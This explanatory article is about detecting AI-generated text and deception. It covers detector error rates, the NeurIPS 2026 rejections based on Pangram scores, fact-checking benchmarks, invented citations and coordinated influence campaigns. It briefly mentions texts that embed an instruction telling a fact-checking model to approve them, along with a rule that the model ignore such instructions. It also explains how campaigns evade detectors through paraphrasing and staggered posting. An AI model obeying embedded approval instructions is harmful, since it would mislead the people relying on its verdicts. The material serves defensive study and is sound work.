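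Length may also matter. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. This is the company's own finding, and hotel reviews are often short enough that the gap could still affect them. The same paper describes the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI as anecdotal. A site with enough old reviews can check for such gaps by calculating the false-positive rate separately for each group of writers it can identify.

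### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026 NeurIPS, a large AI conference, used detector scores to reject papers. Its position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. The track's chairs enforced this rule with the detector Pangram 3.3.2 and explain how in a blog post (NeurIPS, 2026).

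Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags a window if it estimates a probability above 0.75 that the window contains AI-generated text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if only half of each window is machine-written. The chairs tried smaller windows to reduce this problem and tested them on ten papers that ChatGPT had written.

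| Window size | Submissions scoring at least 90% | Submissions scoring 100% | ChatGPT papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 42.7% | 28.2% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 2.2% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | not given | not given | 0 of 10 |

The chairs chose 100 words. The fall from 42.7% to 12.7% is partly due to lost sensitivity, since three of the ten ChatGPT test papers also dropped below 90%. If that were the only cause, about 30% of submissions should still have scored at least 90%. Many of the other submissions that dropped below 90% were probably mixtures of human and machine text, although ten test papers allow only a rough comparison.

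The chairs then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None required | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author with several solo submissions, or with another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

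The 178 rejections made up 18.4% of submissions. The 123 papers in the last row made up 12.7%, as did the papers that scored at least 90%, but the two groups are not the same.

Fairly good evidence suggests that few of the rejected papers were written entirely by humans. The chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none scored even 50%. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 1.9%, or 18 of the 969 submissions. That many errors is unlikely, because when Nakajima and Mizuno ran the same version of Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts, it flagged only one. But both sets of texts had passed peer review, so unpublished drafts by less practised writers could produce more errors.

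It is less certain that every high score reflected a breach of the rule. The chairs tried 12 uses of AI on passages from ten older papers. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading, and flagged the clearly forbidden ones. But ten passages are very few, and in Karr and colleagues' larger test, detectors flagged many abstracts that a model had only polished. It also takes judgment to decide when an edit is heavy enough to count as more than copy-editing, and the chairs called their own terms "inherently ambiguous".

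The second row of the table has another weakness. An earlier rejection is extra evidence only if it is independent of the new score. Someone whose natural style resembles a model's is likely to get high scores on every paper, so a second flag on the same author may repeat the first mistake.

For each of the 123 borderline papers, authors had until 15 June to send an online version history. It had to include a version from before any AI use, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to send an analysis showing that the AI edits had added no new substance. The chairs said they might accept well-argued equivalents. An author who had used no AI would need that option. The other 178 papers normally had no appeal, although anyone wrongly rejected among them had the most to lose. The chairs argued that authors who use AI extensively should keep such records,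 because the research community should not have to do the work of separating careful use from careless use.

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes the dispute that followed a Reddit complaint by an author whose paper had been rejected. Critics objected to circular reasoning, the risk of false positives and the use of a closed commercial tool. The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Pangram's scores were the chairs' main evidence that so many authors had broken the rule, but the older papers and test passages were of known origin. The objection to a closed tool has grown stronger since Pangram retired the version the chairs used.

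Misses can be unfair in a different way. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 400 rewritten abstracts per model and found that it missed 6.5% of those by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. By field, it missed 45% in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Abstracts are much shorter than full papers, so the rates at NeurIPS were probably different. Even so, two authors who broke the same rule in the same way could have had very different chances of rejection, depending on which model they used.

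Some institutions have no procedure in place when an accusation comes. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no final decision when they wrote.

### Estimating how common machine text is

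A site that only wants to know how many of its reviews are machine-written does not need to judge any single one. The share of reviews that a detector flags combines correct flags on machine text with false flags on human text. If *b* is the base rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, then

*flagged share* = *b* × *sensitivity* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *specificity*)

Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978:

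*b* = (*flagged share* + *specificity* − 1) ÷ (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1)

The first detector flagged 580 of the 10,000 reviews, or 5.8%, so *b* = (0.058 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.048 ÷ 0.96 = 0.05, or 500 reviews, which is correct.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied the correction to scientific papers. It measured the false-positive rate on papers from 2020 to 2022 and assumed that the detector missed nothing. On the travel site, the same assumption would give 4.85%, which is slightly too low. Such an estimate is a safe lower one as long as the false-positive rate is right.

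The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If newer models had cut the detector's real sensitivity to 50%, it would flag 345 reviews, and a site that still assumed 97% would estimate a base rate of 2.6%, about half the true figure. The site can use old texts to check the false-positive rate, but not to detect a drop in sensitivity.

This is also the main uncertainty in the estimate by Visokay and colleagues that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Their statistical model extends the correction by letting its two detectors' error rates vary with a page's language, length and type of site, and it gives a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

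| Pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Sites that the rest of the web links to most | 11.6% |
| Sites that it links to least | 27.5% |

The finding that machine text is growing rapidly, mainly on obscure commercial sites, is more secure than the narrow range around 24%. The range is less secure because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a detector that flags human and machine text equally often. This divisor was close to zero for Binoculars on real web pages, so the estimate relies mostly on the open Pangram classifier. Pangram's divisor was about 0.37 on pages without English, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by almost three points.

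The prevalence estimate also depends on the benchmark. The researchers left out test texts that resembled the classifier's training data. Including them would have raised the classifier's apparent sensitivity on fully machine-written English from 0.73 to 0.90 and made the prevalence estimate about 20% too low. Their benchmarks also contain text from older models, so if current models are harder to detect, the true share is above 24%.

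The study covers only pages with at least 500 characters of text and scores a page of reviews as one document. Its 24% figure therefore can't replace a site's own base rate when a moderator is deciding how much to trust a flag on one short hotel review.

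## Checking the claims, the sender and the group of texts

Even with a near-perfect detector, the travel site's moderator cannot tell which of the machine-written reviews describe invented stays. The moderator also needs evidence from beyond the wording about whether the claims are true, who sent the reviews, and what other texts came from the same source.

### Splitting a text into claims

Automated fact-checking usually has three steps: identifying the claims, retrieving evidence and giving a verdict (*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, 2026). Researchers have made good progress on the first two, but the verdict remains difficult because it often requires combining several sources.

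The short hotel review from March contains four claims:

| Claim | Where to look | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The guest stayed two nights in March | The hotel's bookings | Supported if a booking matches |
| The room was quiet | Other guests' reviews of that room | Not enough evidence |
| The breakfast was generous | Nowhere, since this is an opinion | No verdict |
| The pool stayed open until ten | The hotel's notices from that month | Refuted if it closed at nine |

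*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives its models strict rules for this step. A verdict of "supported" requires evidence for the whole claim, so a record that confirms March but not the number of nights is not enough. Copies of a source do not count as additional evidence. If five travel sites repeat the hotel's statement that the pool closes at ten, but a dated photograph of the notice beside the pool shows nine, the verdict is "conflicting". The model must also ignore any instructions in the text it is checking, because a deceptive text could include an instruction to approve it.

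### How well automated checking works

In the easiest test, the program receives the right document and must judge whether that document supports a claim. On LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of this kind, *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that its own system scored 79.51 in November 2026, level with the best published result. The score is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims, so random guessing would give about 50.

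A checker with 79.5% accuracy can still be wrong in most of its rejections. If it were equally accurate on supported and unsupported claims, and 10 of 100 claims were unsupported, it would catch about eight of those and wrongly reject about 18 of the other 90. Fewer than a third of its rejections would be correct. If its errors were independent, it would judge every claim correctly in only about one in ten texts containing ten claims each. *GauntletScore* stores the passages and answers behind each verdict, so a person can retrace a rejection before acting on it.

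Outside such a test, the program must also find the evidence, and researchers can easily make this look simpler than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses fact-checkers' own articles as evidence, but first has a model delete every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. Otherwise the program could copy the verdict, which it cannot do for a rumour that nobody has checked yet. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) includes a test in which the models see only the claim. A model that does nearly as well without evidence is judging from memory or from how false claims tend to sound, so it is a kind of lie classifier.

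A model can have the right evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) gave models false scientific claims with evidence from the relevant studies. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, had the best result, labelling 77% of the claims incorrect when it saw selected passages and 73% when it saw the full study. GPT-5 did better with the full study. Newer models may well do better than both, but the test cannot show whether a model recognises true claims. Every claim was false, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The paper also found that a model can give the same wrong verdict consistently, so asking it again is a poor check.

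### Invented citations

References are unusually easy claims to check because the cited paper either exists or does not. In 2026 Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist who collected "tortured phrases", that a dental journal had cited him. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that he did not recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes between a model inventing a paper and citing a real one with the wrong authors, title or other details.

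Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for such references in 17,842 papers from six conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Their software extracted about 740,000 references, picked out those that seemed to come from the field's own conferences or a large preprint server, and compared each title with the titles in several databases:

*similarity* = 1 − *edits needed* ÷ *length of the longer title*

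The software flagged a reference if no title in the databases had a similarity score of at least 0.9 with the cited title. The score depends on how many characters must be added, removed or changed to make the two titles match, so a 60-character title could have up to six wrong characters and still pass. The researchers then checked the flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one in each paper.

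| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

A single flag usually came from a scanning error or a gap in the databases, and these rarely occur four times in one paper. But 199 of the 295 confirmed papers had only one or two flags, so a conference that examined only heavily flagged papers would miss two thirds of the confirmed ones. The confirmed papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from 0.28% to 2.59% of the total. These are minimum figures, since the software skipped many references and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

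Checking suspect references by hand is essential. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspect references from papers on computing education and confirmed 30 as invented. One of the 30 had a real title and the correct venue, but all the listed authors were wrong.

GPTZero ran a similar search on papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Its tool looked for each reference on the web and in academic databases, and its staff checked the ones it could not find. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the company scanned 4,841 papers and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them, each of which had passed three to five reviewers. The company's head, Edward Tian, told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that about half of the affected papers were probably machine-written or relied heavily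 on AI. The other half also contain invented references, which an editor can identify without deciding whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

An invented reference is weaker evidence of deceit. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. The board said such an error does not necessarily invalidate the content of the author's own paper. Sakai and colleagues add that authors can copy false entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager. An editor can ask the author for a copy of the cited paper, which an author who made a formatting mistake can usually provide. If the author can't provide one, she has at least claimed support from a source she never read.

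Invented references are also evidence of model use across the literature, even though a single one does not show who is to blame for it. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports on a study of biomedical papers, which found that the share with invented references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found higher rates of invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI wording. Language models are the most likely explanation for the rise, but *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the biomedical study could not rule out deliberate manipulation or paper mills, which sell fabricated research.

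### Checking who sent a review

A matching booking shows that somebody paid for a room on those nights, but the review may still be dishonest, and a hotel that pays for reviews can secretly refund the booking. A missing booking is weak evidence of a fake review on its own, because the reviewer's partner may have made the reservation or the reviewer may have booked through another website. It is stronger evidence if the site asks for a booking number, a receipt or the name on the reservation and the reviewer can supply none of them.

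Timing can reveal a group of paid reviews. If a hotel averages two reviews a day and they arrive independently, it should receive 12 or more on about one day in 730,000. But real reviews do not arrive independently. A hotel that emails all its guests after a large wedding may receive 12 honest reviews the next morning, so the site should also check whether the reviewers stayed at the same time.

The US rule on fake reviews depends on this kind of evidence. It prohibits businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist or who never used the product, and from buying reviews that they knew or should have known were false in this way. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the review.

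The rule also covers some reviews that may be true. A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, and its managers may not review it without disclosing their position. A hotel breaks the section on paid reviews if it gives a free breakfast only to guests who post five stars, but not if it gives one to everyone who posts a review. To prove a breach, an investigator therefore needs evidence of payments, instructions or employment, which a detector cannot find in the text. The section on false reviews does not make a website liable merely for hosting them.

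### Checking who sent an email

Three standards help a mail server check where an email came from. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the recipient's server checks against a key that the domain publishes. DMARC then tests whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the visible "From" address.

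A pass shows that the domain's systems authorised the email. But a fraudster may control the domain, and an address one letter away from the hotel's can pass all three checks. An email sent from a real employee's stolen account can pass them too. Failing the checks doesn't prove fraud, because forwarding and mailing lists can make an honest message fail.

A link's destination matters more than its label. If a link says "pay your hotel bill" but leads to a domain unrelated to the hotel, the recipient has a good reason not to pay, even if the message sounds natural. A link to a familiar domain can also be deceptive, because many well-known services let anyone publish a form or a file. The recipient can settle most doubts by calling the hotel on the number from an old bill instead of the one in the message.

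### Checking who wrote an article

An editor who receives an article from an unknown expert can look for the expert's earlier work and contact her through her employer. A biography and photograph are weak evidence because a fraudster can generate both. Searching for the name is a useful first step. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that authors named in invented references were less likely to match real author profiles.

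The editor needs the expert's own confirmation that she sent the article, because a real name is not enough, as Cabanac's experience shows. Her earlier work can show that she knows the subject, and a sudden change of style is a reason to ask how she wrote the piece. Neither check establishes that her claims are true. An editor who treats a lack of earlier work as suspicious will also turn away honest new writers.

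### Scoring a stream of posts

Political posts on social media often come without bookings, receipts or real names, and they are short. In an experiment with 1,122 people that SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes, readers picked out the machine-written post in only 58.6% of comparisons. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, therefore looked for groups of machine-written posts, called micro-campaigns, in five steps:

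1. Generate messages with a GPT model and place them in real social media streams, so that their origin is known.
2. Have several detectors score each message. A detector based on RoBERTa performed best.
3. Pool the scores by user, by period and by topic.
4. Check whether the pooled scores reveal the planted campaigns.
5. Apply the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

The method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. In the election posts, it found growing amounts of machine-written content and coordinated activity.

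Pooling posts by topic and hour works much like pooling the reviews from one account. A poor detector might catch half of machine-written posts and wrongly flag 5% of human ones. In an hour with 200 human posts about one topic, it should flag about ten, with a standard deviation of about three. If 40 of the 200 posts are machine-written, it should flag 20 of those and eight of the other 160. That total of 28 is almost six standard deviations above normal, so something unusual has almost certainly happened. The analyst still cannot tell which eight of the 28 flagged posts are human.

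Pooling texts in several ways helps catch different kinds of campaign. Pooling by user makes a single busy account stand out, but not a hundred accounts that post once each, which may stand out when the texts are pooled by topic and hour.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent, but they are not when honest writers share a template. A charity might send its supporters a model letter to post under their own names. If the detector flags the letter, it will flag all 100 copies, and the supporters will look like a machine-run campaign. The same can happen to guests who answer a hotel's three feedback questions in the same order and have the same chatbot tidy their answers, although their separate bookings would show that they are real guests.

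The planted campaigns are better evidence for Grimme's method than the election result, because real election posts come without reliable labels. Some of the increase could come from people adopting chatbot vocabulary. Labels are also less reliable when AI-generated texts are rare. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified about 1.4% of election texts on X as AI-generated, and a false-positive rate of 1% would make about 70% of those labels wrong. The same study found that roughly 3% of the users who spread such texts accounted for 80% of them. Random errors would produce that much concentration only if a few users also posted far more than everyone else.

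### Which group signals survive rewording

Coordinated accounts leave signs of their coordination, whoever writes the posts. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* studied campaigns that pose as grassroots movements and argued that their coordination is hard to hide because paid participants have little motivation to vary their posts and any campaign has to repeat its message. Language models weaken the first reason, since participants can use them to vary the wording with almost no effort.

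*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much this matters. The study planted model-written campaigns about fictional events among up to 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Most campaigns had ten channels, which also published ordinary posts to disguise their purpose. The table gives the AUROC for telling campaign channels from real ones.

| Signal | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
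|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copied a text | 0.36 to 0.53 when each channel paraphrased it |
| Simultaneous posting | 0.95 to 0.97 when all posted within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 when they posted over six hours |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 with one vaguer post a day |

To compare meanings, a program turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its content, and this worked even when half of a campaign was in Russian and half in English. The researchers then measured the tie between each pair of channels:

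*strength of tie* = *matching pairs of posts* ÷ √(*posts by the first channel* × *posts by the second*)

Two channels with 40 posts each and 10 matching pairs have a tie of 0.25, while two news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matching pairs have a tie of only 0.05. Without this correction for the number of posts, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns because they all cover the same events.

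The method did badly against the quietest campaign, despite the AUROC of 0.87. On average, fewer than one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to that campaign. To catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, an analyst would have had to wrongly flag 16.6% of the genuine channels, or about 32 of 195. These errors included 30% of the channels on alternative geopolitics and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. The groups are small, but the reason is clear enough: channels that relay the same sources resemble one another. An organisation that banned channels on this evidence would silence some political communities far more than others.

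A campaign's success can make its members harder to identify. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which models ran all the channels. Some ordinary channels repeated the campaign's story after seeing it, and the detector often flagged them too. The simulated channels were already about 40 times as similar in meaning as real ones, and no method could find the campaigns among them. Real channels may never become that similar, but as more honest people write with models, similar posts will become weaker evidence of coordination.

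### What exposed actual operations

In November 2024 the researcher Elise Thomas found several dozen accounts on X that used generative AI to support Donald Trump. She told DW (*AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election*, 2024) that she developed a sense for such accounts, then confirmed her suspicions by looking for model refusals and confessions in their posts. The decisive evidence was in the wording, but it came from an operator's carelessness rather than a general machine style. A Clemson University report, *digital yard signs*, describes a network of at least 686 accounts that tried to influence the same election. They produced over 130,000 posts, or about 190 each, so an analyst has plenty of text to pool even if each post is very short.

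A model's provider can see evidence that nobody else has. In June 2025 OpenAI reported on an operation, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to write short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu for several social networks. The operators had also used ChatGPT to draft a performance review describing how they ran the operation, and their activity on social media closely matched it. Comments that short would have been hard for a detector to classify. The operators' account records linked the comments to one another and to a plan, which is much better evidence of an intention to mislead. This method works only when operators use a provider that keeps and examines such records.

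Outsiders without those records can suspect a covert operation where there may be none. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that the attacks had silenced Russian bots supporting the German party AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline in activity. That undermines the claim, but it does not prove that every account is genuine, since an operator could have used servers elsewhere.
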